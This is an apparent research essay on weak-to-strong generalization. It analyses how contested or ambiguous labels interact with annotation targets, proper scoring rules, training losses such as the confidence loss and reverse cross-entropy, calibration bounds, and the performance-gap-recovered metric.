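The experimenter can also try to remove the ambiguity by writing a rule. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive annotation, which asks people what they think, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply a belief set out in guidelines. They tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts with three groups of 20 annotators, measuring agreement again with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect. Agreement was 0.20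 in the group asked whether they personally found each post hateful, 0.78 in the group given detailed guidelines, and 0.15 in a control group given only a short definition of hate speech. The short definition didn't help, so the higher agreement came from the detail in the guidelines.

This target suits a company that has to treat similar posts alike. It also makes the chosen standard visible, so people who dislike it can dispute the written policy. And it gives the student the clearest justification for overriding its supervisor on items that would otherwise be contested. If the policy classifies mockingly calling someone a politician as an insult, a student that applies the rule correctly can overrule a supervisor that missed it, much as it can on the chess puzzle.

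Written rules have gaps, though. Röttger and colleagues mention that Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of guidelines, and that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 disagreed even when both models worked from the full moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. In one case, Gemma classed a post as intolerance because it targeted Christians, while Qwen classed it as rude because of its crude language, and a rule in the policy supported each label.

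More detailed rules help reduce ambiguity. When O'Herlihy and Català had the same 37,286 decisions audited under three versions of the same community rules, their measure of ambiguity fell by 10.8 percentage points as the rules became more specific. They don't think platforms should always make their rules more specific, because precise rules can create loopholes and vague ones leave moderators room for judgment. Where the policy still doesn't decide a case, the student should answer "underdetermined", a label from *RuleSafe-VL*, and the experimenter should treat that as the correct answer.

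A policy for settling ambiguous cases can also hide which cases were ambiguous. Högberg and colleagues describe a well-known dataset of mushrooms, based on a field guide, that labels each one edible or poisonous. Its creator put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class. That rule is sensible for deciding what to eat, but the dataset doesn't record which mushrooms were unknown, so a student that correctly recognized one as unknown couldn't get credit for it. Experimenters who adopt such a policy should therefore record which items needed it.

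### Whose answers count

All four targets depend on people to vote, decide which reasons are acceptable, or write the policy. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of how annotators label sexism in Arabic, notes that people's beliefs and identities can shape what they find offensive. Röttger and colleagues cite evidence that annotators who aren't Black are more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and that young adults and LGBTQ+ people are more likely to rate random social media comments as toxic.

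The target can depend heavily on the mix of groups in the population. Suppose 10% of one group and 80% of another would call a comment offensive. If the first group is four times as large as the second, the overall share is 24%. If the groups are equally large, it is 45%. A student that answers 0.24 matches the overall share in the first case exactly but describes neither group well.

Xu and colleagues suggest treating annotation like a survey, in which researchers name the population they want to represent and recruit annotators to match it. They also suggest measuring minority regret, or how much worse a smaller group fares than it would with a model built for that group. This is hard to do with three labels per item, and existing data often fall far short. Högberg and colleagues note that OpenAI aligned a version of GPT-3 with the help of 40 contractors, whom its own researchers called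 unrepresentative of the people who would use or be affected by the model. An experimenter who uses old gold labels is relying on the judgments of whichever annotators made them.

Sometimes the population should be a single person. The person whom the weak supervisor represents may be asking the student to learn that person's own taste, such as which of two chat answers they prefer. Chew and colleagues' framework allows for this, since it can assume either one truth per item or a separate truth for each annotator. If the supervisor is the person whose taste matters, correcting them toward the public average would be a mistake, however well the student knows the public. The student should still correct the supervisor's slips and aim for the answer the supervisor would stand by on reflection.

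### Disputes that turn out to have an answer

People can also disagree for years about a question that has an answer. A more capable model might find a fact that all of the annotators missed, which would mean the item was hard but not ambiguous. Högberg and colleagues call it a conundrum that researchers use human-made labels to judge systems that are supposed to surpass the people who made the labels. If the experimenter rules out the possibility that a disputed item has an answer, the student can never get credit for resolving the dispute.

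However, a student can be confident about an item without having resolved it. Lang and colleagues train a separate predictor of whether the strong model knows the answer to a question. If the predictor's score is above a set threshold, the strong model's label replaces the weak one. Otherwise the weak label stays, with some smoothing across similar questions. This rule is reasonable for clear items, but for the politician remark it isn't obvious what "knowing the answer" would mean, and a high score might only show that the model labels such remarks consistently.

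A fairer test is to get the student's reason and show it, along with the best reason on the other side, to the annotators who disagree. If the reason is that a word has a technical meaning, or that a snake lives only in one desert, the annotators can check it and withdraw their labels. The item is then clear, and the override succeeded. If they understand the reason and still stand by their labels, the student has added another reading without settling the item. This could happen with the question of whether a teddy bear is a bear, which no hidden fact is likely to settle.

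The reasons should contain something people can check, since annotators may otherwise accept an argument merely because it is well written. As when sorting the items, the experimenter should review the student's answers that match the gold label as well as those that don't.

### How the score picks the winner

An experimenter who chooses a score also chooses a target, even without having thought about targets. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial language models as judges of toxic text. The judge that looked best under the usual validation methods performed 34% worse than the one they selected by allowing for several reasonable ratings.

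The same thing happens on a single item. Suppose that 70% of people would call a comment insulting, and that the gold label comes from one person drawn at random. Accuracy depends only on which label the student favors, so a student that puts the probability of "insulting" at 0.7 and one that puts it at 0.99 both have an expected accuracy of 70%.

Two other common scores can. Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the student gave to the gold label. The expected log loss for an answer of 0.7 is

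−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61

and for 0.99 it is

−0.7 ln 0.99 − 0.3 ln 0.01 ≈ 1.39

Lower is better, so the student that answers 0.99 does much worse. Squared error is the square of the difference between the student's probability of "insulting" and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Its expected value is 0.21 for the student that answers 0.7 and 0.29 for the one that answers 0.99.

Log loss and squared error are examples of *proper scoring rules*, which reward a forecaster for stating the probabilities they actually believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write S(P, Q) for the expected score of a forecast P when outcomes follow the distribution Q. A rule is proper if

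S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P

so that no forecast beats the true distribution. It is strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. They treat high scores as good, so the inequality turns around for a loss. Accuracy is proper by this definition, because 0.7 does as well as anything else, but it isn't strictly proper, because 0.99 ties with it. Log loss and squared error are both strictly proper.

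If the weak label on this item was 0.6, the possible responses compare as follows:

| Student's answer | Response to the weak label | Expected accuracy | Expected log loss | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Sharpens it to the human share | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | Reproduces it | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| 0.55 | Moves toward 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| 0.99 | Sharpens it far past the human share | 0.70 | 1.39 | 0.29 |
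| 0.2 | Overrides it | 0.30 | 1.19 | 0.46 |

Sharpening can help, since moving from 0.6 to 0.7 gives the best result in the table. For a student's answer q, the expected squared error on this item is 0.21 + (q − 0.7)². The 0.21 is unavoidable because people disagree, and the second term grows as the student's answer moves away from the human share of 0.7. Sharpening to 0.8 therefore gives the same error as copying the weak label of 0.6, and sharpening beyond 0.8 gives a larger one.

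The two proper rules differ on which response is worst. Log loss ranks the extreme sharpening last, because the student gave a probability of 0.01 to something that happens 30% of the time. Squared error ranks the override last. Strict propriety guarantees that 0.7 scores best, but it doesn't determine how the other responses are ranked.

A proper score also doesn't protect the experimenter from using the wrong gold label. If the label is the majority verdict of a large panel instead of one person's answer, it will almost always be "insulting". The log loss is then about 0.36 for an answer of 0.7 and 0.01 for 0.99, so the same rule rewards sharpening. A proper score favors the probabilities of whatever process produced the labels, so the experimenter has to make sure that process matches the target. Using such a score in the PGR formula also requires care. Gneiting and Raftery show that ratios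 of this form are generally not proper, although for squared error the problem becomes negligible with many items.

Burns and colleagues also measure how often the student and its supervisor give the same answer, and they treat agreement above the supervisor's accuracy as a sign that the student is copying errors. On contested items, we can't interpret agreement this way until we have chosen a target. Suppose the supervisor gives a comment a 0.7 probability of being insulting. If the target is the human split and people divide 70/30, the student can do no better than copy that label. If people divide 30/70, or if the target is a policy under which the comment isn't insulting, a student that copies the label is copying an error.

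## What the training loss does to a contested item

An experimenter can choose the human split as the target for a contested comment and still train the student toward something else, because training uses only the weak labels. What the student learns from those labels depends on the *loss function*, a formula for how far the student's answer is from the label. Training adjusts the student to make the loss smaller.

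Suppose the weak supervisor gives a comment a 0.6 probability of being insulting. Call this weak label w and the student's own probability p. For each loss, we can find the p that minimizes it. This minimum shows which way the loss pushes the student on every comment of this kind. A real student won't reach it exactly. Burns and colleagues made only two passes through the data in their language tasks, and adjusting the student on one comment also changes its answers to others.

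### Soft and hard labels

The standard loss is cross-entropy, which is the log loss the student would expect if w were the true chance of "insulting":

CE = −w ln p − (1 − w) ln(1 − p)

The slope of the loss in p is (p − w) / (p(1 − p)). This is negative when p is below w and positive when p is above it, so the minimum is at p = w. A student trained on the soft label 0.6 therefore moves toward 0.6. The formula does not include the human split, so the loss would be the same whether readers divided 60/40 or 95/5 on the comment. If the student ends up closer to the human split than its supervisor was, the cause is pretraining or the labels on other items.

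Converting the weak label of 0.6 to a hard label rounds it up to 1. The loss becomes −ln p, where p is the probability the student assigns to that label, and it keeps falling until p reaches 1. A weak label of 0.99 would have produced the same hard label, so the supervisor's doubt about this comment is lost.

A student trained on hard labels can still learn an intermediate probability if similar comments have different labels. Suppose the student can't tell 100 comments apart, so it gives each the same probability p of being "insulting". If 60 of them are labeled "insulting", their total loss is −60 ln p − 40 ln(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.6. But if the supervisor gives 0.6 to all 100 comments, rounding labels every one "insulting" and training pushes p toward 1. To avoid this, the experimenter can draw each hard label at random, with a 0.6 probability of "insulting".

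Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that hard labels drawn this way have the same expected loss as soft labels. A draw gives a loss of −ln p with probability w and −ln(1 − p) with probability 1 − w, and the weighted average of the two is the cross-entropy formula. They tested drawn labels on 10,000 photographs with about 50 human votes each, drawing a new label for every training photograph on each pass. The log loss against the human votes was 0.505 with drawn labels, 0.510 with soft labels and 0.728 with majority labels.

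The labels have to keep changing, though. In a further test, the log loss was 0.503 when the labels were redrawn on every pass, 0.546 when they were redrawn every five passes, and 0.669 when they were redrawn every fifty. Presumably the student can memorize a label that stays the same for several passes.

Most datasets have one fixed label per item. Xie, He and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Ambiguous Data with Hard Labels*, imitated this by blending pairs of photographs and labeling each blend with one of its two classes, drawn in proportion to the mix. On ordinary photographs in a ten-class task, a classifier trained with cross-entropy reached 73.8% accuracy. One trained with a method that treats the label as evidence for its own class, but not against the others, reached 81.8%. Ambiguous training items can therefore make a student worse on clear test items. The effect is probably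 much smaller in an ordinary dataset, since every training image in this experiment was a blend.

Soft labels taken from human votes also help a model to be unsure about the items that people are unsure about. When Singh and colleagues replaced majority labels with the full spread of votes, the correlation between the model's uncertainty and people's rose from 0.13 to 0.28 on sentence pairs and from 0.35 to 0.49 on photographs. Both correlations are still modest, and a weak supervisor's soft labels are a poorer source than human votes, because cross-entropy trains the student to reproduce the supervisor's 0.6 whether the doubt comes from the item's ambiguity or the supervisor's lack of skill.

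### The confidence loss

To discourage the student from copying its supervisor's mistakes, Burns and colleagues added a term that makes it more confident in its own answers, even where these conflict with the weak labels. The resulting *confidence loss* is cross-entropy with a new target, which mixes the weak label with the student's own guess, hardened to 0 or 1:

target = (1 − α) × w + α × hardened guess

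Over the first fifth of training, the weight α rises from 0 to its full value, which is 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest.

The loss is still cross-entropy, so it is lowest when the student's prediction matches the target. At a weight of 0.75, a student that leans toward "insulting" gets a target of 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 = 0.90, and one that leans the other way gets 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. At a weight of 0.5, the targets are 0.80 and 0.30. The same weak label can therefore be sharpened or overridden, depending on which side the student already favors. If readers divide 60/40, plain cross-entropy on the weak label would have been exactly right, and the confidence loss at a weight of 0.75 moves the student 0.30 too high or 0.45 too low.

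At a weight of 0.75, the weak label on an item also has little influence over the student's final answer to it. If the student's guess is 0, a weak label of 1 raises the target to only 0.25. The supervisor can still change the student's answer early in training, while α is small, or through its labels on other items.

The cutoff for hardening makes the targets for contested items less predictable. Because they had balanced the classes, Burns and colleagues set the cutoff so that exactly half of the examples in each batch counted as 1, instead of fixing it at 0.5. Suppose the student gives our comment 0.6 in a batch of 32, and at least 16 of the other examples score higher. Its hardened guess is then 0 and its target is 0.15, although the student and the supervisor both favored "insulting". In a batch where it scored in the upper half, its target would be 0.90. Clear items that the student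 understands score far from the cutoff, so their hardened guesses rarely switch, but many contested comments will score close to it because the student is unsure of them.

On the original language tasks, the method raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but it did slightly worse than plain cross-entropy for smaller students. The method increases a student's confidence in its own guesses, so it helps only when enough of those guesses are right, and it can otherwise make the student worse. The student with a PGR of −11% in Lang and colleagues' experiments was trained with this loss, while a student trained on the same weak labels with plain cross-entropy did slightly better than the supervisor.

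### Reverse cross-entropy

Another way to produce a confident student is to swap the roles of the label and the student in the formula:

RCE = −p ln w − (1 − p) ln(1 − w)

This is *reverse cross-entropy*. It is a straight line in p with slope −ln(w / (1 − w)). At w = 0.5 the slope is zero, so the loss is the same whatever the student answers and doesn't move the student in either direction. At w = 0.6 the slope is about −0.41. The loss falls from 0.92 at p = 0 to 0.51 at p = 1, so the student moves toward certainty that the comment is insulting. The same happens for any weak label above 0.5.

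The strength of the pull depends on where the student starts. Networks adjust the log-odds of an answer, ln(p / (1 − p)). On that scale, the pull from cross-entropy is w − p, and the pull from reverse cross-entropy is ln(w / (1 − w)) × p(1 − p). For an undecided student at 0.5, the two are almost equal, at 0.100 and 0.101. When the student reaches 0.6, which equals w, cross-entropy stops pulling, but reverse cross-entropy still pulls upward at 0.097. For a student at 0.05, which is confident that the comment isn't insulting, cross-entropy pulls at 0.55 and reverse cross-entropy at 0.02. In a short training run, reverse cross-entropy would therefore make an undecided student more confident but barely change a student that confidently disagrees with the weak label.

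Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, recommend reverse cross-entropy for uncertain supervision. They shrank labels toward 0.5 until a label of 1 became 0.5005. Students trained with reverse cross-entropy kept high accuracy, while those trained with cross-entropy got much worse. This is useful if the supervisor's doubt comes from lack of skill, because a slight preference for the right answer is then worth amplifying. On a contested item, the doubt may be the most accurate part of the label, and reverse cross-entropy trains the student to discard it.

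They also propose a combined loss that uses reverse cross-entropy for the weak labels with the lowest confidence and ordinary cross-entropy for the rest. Oddly, this makes the student most certain about the items its supervisor was least certain about. If 0.6 counts as low confidence and 0.95 doesn't, the student moves toward 1 on the first comment and toward 0.95 on the second.

Reverse cross-entropy had mixed effects on accuracy. On a dataset about the harmlessness of chat answers, it did worse than cross-entropy for five of six pairs of models. On HH-RLHF, which records which of two chat answers people preferred, it did better for all six, by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. HH-RLHF probably has more contested items, since even the best student agreed with its gold labels only 71% of the time. But gains in accuracy don't show that the student's extra confidence was justified.

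Reverse cross-entropy is easy to confuse with *reverse KL divergence*, which equals reverse cross-entropy minus the entropy of the student's answer. (Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and it is zero when the student is certain.) Reverse KL is zero when the student matches the label and positive otherwise, so on our comment it is smallest when the student answers 0.6. Singh and colleagues write that reverse KL is smallest when the student puts everything on the most popular class, but that is true of reverse cross-entropy instead. A model that can't match the whole label may still settle on one class under reverse KL, but the loss isn't lower just because an answer is more certain.

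Burns and colleagues also tried a target proportional to the product of the two models' probabilities. The target's log-odds are the student's current log-odds plus the weak label's, which are 0.41 for a weak label of 0.6. With that label, the target is always above the student's current probability, so training pushes the student toward 1. A weak label of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, so the target equals the student's current probability and doesn't move it.

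The table compares the losses on a single item whose prediction the student can adjust freely. For the confidence loss, the first number applies if the student's hardened guess is "insulting" and the second if it isn't.

| Loss | Weak label 0.6 | Weak label 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, soft label | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Cross-entropy, label rounded to the likelier class | Toward 1 | Depends on how ties break |
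| Cross-entropy, label redrawn on each pass | 0.60 on average | 0.50 on average |
| Confidence loss, weight 0.5 | 0.80 or 0.30 | 0.75 or 0.25 |
| Confidence loss, weight 0.75 | 0.90 or 0.15 | 0.875 or 0.125 |
| Reverse cross-entropy | Toward 1 | No pull |
| Equal parts cross-entropy and reverse cross-entropy | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Reverse KL divergence | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Product of the two models' probabilities | Toward 1 | No pull |

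Of the losses in the table, only the confidence loss reliably makes the student favor one answer when the weak label is 0.5. None of the losses distinguishes a supervisor that lacks skill from one whose label correctly reflects a split among readers.

### The argument for confident students

Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for preferring confident students. Their analysis covers Bregman divergences, a family of error measures that includes squared error and KL divergence. For cross-entropy, their main result has this form, with every term averaged over items and training runs:

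student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + residual

The misfit is the KL divergence of the student's answers from the weak labels, which equals the reverse cross-entropy minus the student's entropy. Subtracting the misfit therefore adds the student's entropy to the right-hand side. Xu and colleagues conclude from this that lower entropy, meaning more confident answers, helps the student beat its supervisor.

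Suppose every reader finds our comment insulting. A weak label of 0.6 then has a log loss of 0.51, and a student at 0.99 cuts this to 0.01, so the advice works in this case. If readers instead divide 60/40, the weak label already has the lowest possible expected log loss, 0.67, and the student at 0.99 has a loss of 1.85. The misfit is 0.46 in both cases. With a residual of zero, the inequality would put the student's loss in the divided case at 0.21 or less, which no student can reach on this item. Since the student's actual loss is 1.85, the residual must be at least 1.63.

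The inequality still holds, but the advice depends on the residual staying small as the student grows more confident. On a contested item with a well-judged weak label, the residual grows faster than the misfit. Adding the student's entropy to ordinary cross-entropy with equal weight would have a milder effect, moving the minimum for our comment from 0.6 to about 0.82. That would be an improvement if 80% of readers found the comment insulting, but not if 60% did.

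Another part of the analysis suits contested items better. The residual vanishes when the student matches an average of the weak supervisors that could have produced it. That average can't be computed directly, so Xu and colleagues approximated it by training several supervisors on separate parts of the data and averaging their answers. Students trained on these averages had a lower test loss than students of a single supervisor. If three supervisors gave our comment 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, averaging their log-odds would give about 0.60, and a student that matched this average would preserve their shared uncertainty. Averaging reduces the effect of individual supervisors' quirks, but not of tendencies they all share.

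### Labels that are easy to imitate

Because the student sees the data only twice, its answer on a comment depends heavily on the labels of similar comments, and so on whether the weak labels follow a pattern it can learn.

Burns and colleagues tested this by making several sets of weak labels with the same accuracy but different errors. They started from gold labels and flipped enough of them to match a real weak supervisor's error rate. They flipped labels at random in one set, and in others they flipped the labels of the longest examples or of the examples on which the strong ceiling was least confident. PGR varied widely between the sets. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout training, but they quickly learned to copy errors that depended on length.

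Flipping the labels the ceiling is least confident about comes closest of these to imitating a supervisor that mislabels contested items. But a ceiling can also be unsure about an item that is hard but not contested. The flipped labels also always contradict the gold label, whereas a real supervisor would often agree with it on a contested item.

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial by adding a sentence to every prompt that revealed the weak label, such as "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" The average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 with plain cross-entropy, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The uncertainty on the 0.046 was ±0.108, so the confidence loss helped on a few tasks but not reliably.

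Suppose first that the weak labels on ambiguous items are random. The student will tend to average them, as it does with random flips on clear items. If 20% of the labels on clearly insulting comments are random mistakes, the student moves toward a probability of 0.8 for "insulting" and still favors the right answer every time. If the labels on contested comments come out "insulting" 60% of the time, the student moves toward 0.6, the supervisor's overall rate, but there is no correct answer for it to recover. Even so, 0.6 may still be a good answer if the supervisor's rate happens to match the share of readers who take offense.

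Suppose the supervisor follows a labeling convention, such as calling every jab at a named person an insult. The labels are then almost as easy to predict as if the prompt contained them. A capable student will learn the convention and may apply it more consistently than the supervisor did. This counts as success if the experimenter's target is a policy with the same rule, but not if the target is the split in human judgments, because the student has learned to be certain about comments people disagree about.

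Real weak labels probably combine a convention with some noise. Burns and colleagues tested this combination on science questions by adding random flips to the labels of the easily imitated classifier. The student almost matched the original classifier's accuracy because it removed the noise but kept the pattern. On contested items, the student would therefore learn a cleaner version of the supervisor's convention.

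A strong student may be more likely to copy the conventions of human supervisors than those of a small model. In the 2023 experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, which suggests that a small model's mistakes are hard for large models to fit. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably represent human behavior well, and so could imitate a human supervisor much more easily.

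### How imitation affects calibration

If the supervisor is *calibrated*, copying its confidence might at least keep the student calibrated too. A model is calibrated if 60% of the comments to which it gives 0.6 have the gold label "insulting".

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, offer a bound on how far the two models' calibration can differ. They measure the gap between a model's stated probability and the actual frequency, average it over items and add it up over classes. The result, called the marginal calibration error or MCE, runs from 0 to 2. Their theorem states that

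|student's MCE − supervisor's MCE| ≤ 2√(1 − e^(−d))

where d is the average KL divergence between the weak labels and the student's answers. A divergence of 0.1 is roughly what results from moving every weak label of 0.6 to 0.8. At d = 0.1, the right-hand side is 2 × √0.095, or about 0.62.

This bound is very loose. With two classes, an MCE of 0.62 means that the student's probabilities miss the actual frequencies by 31 percentage points on average, and the bound would allow this even with a perfectly calibrated supervisor. If 60% of the comments had the gold label "insulting", raising every answer from 0.6 to 0.8 would produce an MCE of only 0.4. The smallest models in the study, trained on gold labels, had errors of about 0.08 and 0.10 on this scale. Reducing the slack to 0.1 would require a divergence of about 0.0025, so the student could hardly differ from its supervisor.

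The theorem also fails in some cases. One counterexample is a balanced set of clear yes/no questions with a supervisor that always answers 0.5. The supervisor is perfectly calibrated because half of the correct answers are "yes". A student that always gives 0.51 to the correct answer is right every time, but its MCE is 0.98 because it is only 51% confident. The divergence between the two is about 0.0002, for which the bound allows their MCEs to differ by only 0.03. Experimenters should therefore measure the student's calibration directly instead of inferring it from the supervisor's.

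Yao and colleagues' experiments are more useful than the bound. As students trained for longer on the same weak labels, their accuracy and calibration error both fell toward the supervisor's level. The largest GPT-2 model eventually became less accurate than the smallest one, which had supervised it. Longer imitation therefore improved the students' calibration but reduced the independence from the supervisor that they need on clear items.

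A student can be well calibrated and still handle contested items badly. Suppose a test has 50 comments that everyone finds insulting and 50 that divide readers evenly, and each gold label comes from one reader. A student that gives all 100 comments a 0.75 probability of being labeled "insulting" is calibrated, because about 75 of them will have that label. But it is too unsure about the first 50 comments and too confident about the rest.

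### Replacing the weak label

Some methods change the label before the loss sees it. The selective training of Lang and colleagues uses a threshold of 0.8 for its predictor of whether the strong model knows the answer. Below the threshold, the new label is

0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × weighted average of labels on similar questions

For our comment, this gives a value between 0.54 and 0.64, so the student stays close to the weak label. Above the threshold, the supervisor's uncertainty drops out and the student trains on its own label. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the predictor.

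With a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter student, the method raised PGR over plain training on weak labels from 45% to 71% on science questions and from 21% to 45% on questions about everyday situations. Without the predictor, PGR on the everyday questions fell back to 21%, so that gain depended on replacing weak labels with the student's own answers.

Lang and colleagues trained the predictor to tell whether the strong model's answers to school science questions matched the gold labels. Science questions mostly have one right answer, so the predictor had little chance to learn what a contested item looks like. It also transferred unevenly to other tasks. Given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the predictor ranked the first higher 89% of the time on a second set of science questions but 48% of the time on math problems, where guessing would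 score 50%. Training it on contested items wouldn't fix this, because it would learn to predict when the model agrees with whoever wrote the gold label. An experimenter could instead keep known contested items out of the replacement step and train on their human vote shares, if those are available.

*Label refinement* has the strong model read a set of examples labeled by the weak supervisor, work out what kind of answer they call for, and write a new label for each item. This seems promising for contested items because the weak labels may show which convention to follow even where the supervisor applies it badly.

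In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) analyze this as a problem of identifying a hidden concept, such as a persona or a style of answering. A labeling convention is also a hidden concept. Suppose our comment would have a 0.9 chance of being labeled "insulting" under a broad convention and a 0.2 chance under a narrow one. The target is the narrow convention, but the examples leave the strong model only 80% sure of this. Its refined label is then 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34, instead of the target's 0.2. Relabeling more comments doesn't remove the error, because each new label contains the same mixture of conventions.

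Somerstep and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, refinement and direct training on weak labels both leave errors of this kind, while a third procedure can avoid them. This procedure separates the concepts in the strong model's own answers, uses the weak labels to identify which concepts the task requires, and relies on the strong model to carry them out. They tested a simplified version in a small experiment that taught GPT-4o-mini a persona using weak labels from four smaller models. Direct training made the model less accurate, and refinement kept it accurate but did not fully transfer the persona. The third procedure transferred the persona without losing accuracy.

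Somerstep and colleagues describe the full procedure as idealized and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. The simplified version also chooses the single concept closest to the weak labels. That suits a target defined by one written policy, but if readers split 60/40 because they follow two conventions, a student trained this way would learn only one of them.

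## How ambiguous test items change performance gap recovered

Contested comments affect the student's score as well as its training, because the test set contains some too, each with a single gold label. PGR compares the supervisor, student and ceiling on the same test, so any arbitrariness in those labels drops out of the ratio if all three are equally accurate on the ambiguous items. But the supervisor and ceiling trained on gold labels and the student didn't, which can give them an advantage on these items.

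### Separating the clear items from the ambiguous ones

Let a be the share of test items that are ambiguous. Write W, S and C for the accuracies of the weak supervisor, student and ceiling on the clear items, and W′, S′ and C′ for their accuracies on the ambiguous ones. A model's accuracy on the whole test is the weighted average of its two accuracies, so

PGR = [(1 − a)(S − W) + a(S′ − W′)] / [(1 − a)(C − W) + a(C′ − W′)]

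Let R be the PGR on the clear items alone, (S − W) / (C − W), and let G be the gap between ceiling and supervisor on the whole test. Rearranging gives the amount by which the ambiguous items move PGR:

PGR − R = a[(S′ − W′) − R(C′ − W′)] / G

Including the ambiguous items leaves performance gap recovered (PGR) unchanged only if the three models are equally accurate on them, whatever that accuracy is, or if the student recovers the same fraction R of the gap on them as on the other items.

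Suppose that 80% of the items are clear and 20% are ambiguous. On the clear items, the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the student 85% and the ceiling 95%, so R is 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.60. These accuracies are illustrative because no published study seems to have computed PGR separately on ambiguous items. The rows of the table differ in what information the models have about the labeling convention. The accuracies on clear items are the same in every row except the last, where the ceiling falls to 92%. Each group of three numbers gives the supervisor, student and ceiling in that order.

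| What the models have learned | Accuracy on ambiguous items | Accuracy on the whole test | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the convention | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.66, 0.78, 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Only the ceiling knows it | 0.50, 0.50, 0.70 | 0.66, 0.78, 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Supervisor and ceiling know it, and the student ignores it | 0.65, 0.50, 0.70 | 0.69, 0.78, 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Supervisor and ceiling know it, and the student copies the supervisor | 0.65, 0.65, 0.70 | 0.69, 0.81, 0.90 | 0.57 |
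| Nobody knows it, and contested training labels have made the ceiling worse on clear items | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.66, 0.78, 0.836 | 0.68 |

The student is equally good at the clear items in every row, yet its PGR ranges from 0.43 to 0.68.

When nobody knows the convention, the ambiguous items shrink the student's gain from 0.15 to 0.12 and the gap from 0.25 to 0.20, which leaves PGR at 0.60. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical paper, writes PGR in terms of excess risk, which is a model's error beyond that of the best possible predictor. Subtracting the same unavoidable error from all three models doesn't change the differences between them. Error from not knowing a labeling convention doesn't cancel in this way, because the best predictor of the gold labels would know the convention, so the error counts toward a model's excess risk.

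The formula works for accuracy and any other score that averages over items, including squared error, but not for every score that researchers use in PGR. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that repeated the 2023 experiments with open models, used ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive item above a random negative one. ROC AUC averages over pairs, so if 20% of the positive items and 20% of the negative items are ambiguous, 36% of the pairs contain at least one ambiguous item. How a model ranks a clear item against an ambiguous one depends partly on its skill with the clear item, so ambiguous items can change this version of PGR even when no model can predict their gold labels.

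### Conventions that the student sees only second-hand

Training on gold labels can teach the supervisor and the ceiling model how annotators tend to resolve ambiguous items. Unless the student learned this convention in pretraining, it can learn only as much of it as the supervisor's labels reflect.

ImageNet has conventions of this kind. In *Multi-label Iterated Learning for Image Classification with Label Ambiguity*, Rajeswar, Rodríguez and colleagues (2021) point out that training on one label per image exposes a model to biases in the labeling process, such as a preference for centered objects. If a photograph shows a car in the center and a house to one side, either label is defensible, but a model that has learned this preference can guess that the gold label is "car".

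In the AlexNet experiment, the supervisor and the ceiling model both learned from ImageNet's labels. The student's features came from a network trained without labels, so the student could learn ImageNet's labeling conventions only from AlexNet's answers.

If only the ceiling model has learned the convention, PGR falls from 0.60 to 0.50 in the example, where 20% of items are ambiguous. The drop grows with the share of ambiguous items, and at 40% PGR would be 0.39.

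A score of 0.50 is fair if the target is a policy that contains the same convention. But if the target is the split in people's judgments, that score penalizes the student for not guessing which side the annotators took.

The ceiling's accuracy of 0.70 on the ambiguous items could also come from predicting the side most people favor, with no convention involved, if people divide 70/30 and one person supplies each gold label. Such predictions reflect real knowledge about people, and an experimenter who wants the majority verdict should give credit for them. Accuracy alone can't distinguish that knowledge from knowledge of the annotators' habits.

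PGR is lowest, at 0.43, when the supervisor has also learned the convention and the student ignores it. The student is still 15 points better than the supervisor on clear items, but 15 points worse on ambiguous ones. If it copies the supervisor on the ambiguous items, PGR rises to 0.57. A student that avoids the supervisor's inconsistencies and applies the convention as well as the ceiling does would reach 0.62.

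Copying the convention adds three points to the student's accuracy on the whole test. The student would have to raise its accuracy on clear items from 0.85 to 0.8875 to gain as much. The gain from copying can reverse a comparison between two training methods. Suppose one method produces a student that is right on 85% of clear items and copies the convention, and another produces a student that is right on 88% and ignores it. The second student does better on the items that have right answers, but its PGR is 0.54, against 0.57 for the first. An experimenter who picks the method with the higher PGR would get the student that imitates the supervisor more, although the experiment is meant to find students that don't just imitate.

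Experimenters' choices can also pass a convention to the student. Burns and colleagues say they checked students against the gold labels many times while developing their methods, although they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks. They also tried stopping each student's training at the point where it scored best on the gold test labels, which they describe as cheating. In the language tasks, this raised PGR by 15 percentage points over training to the end. Most of the gain presumably came from stopping before the student had learned to copy real mistakes. But on ambiguous items, choosing the stopping point this way favors whichever version of the student matches the annotators' habits.

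### A ceiling that contested labels have lowered

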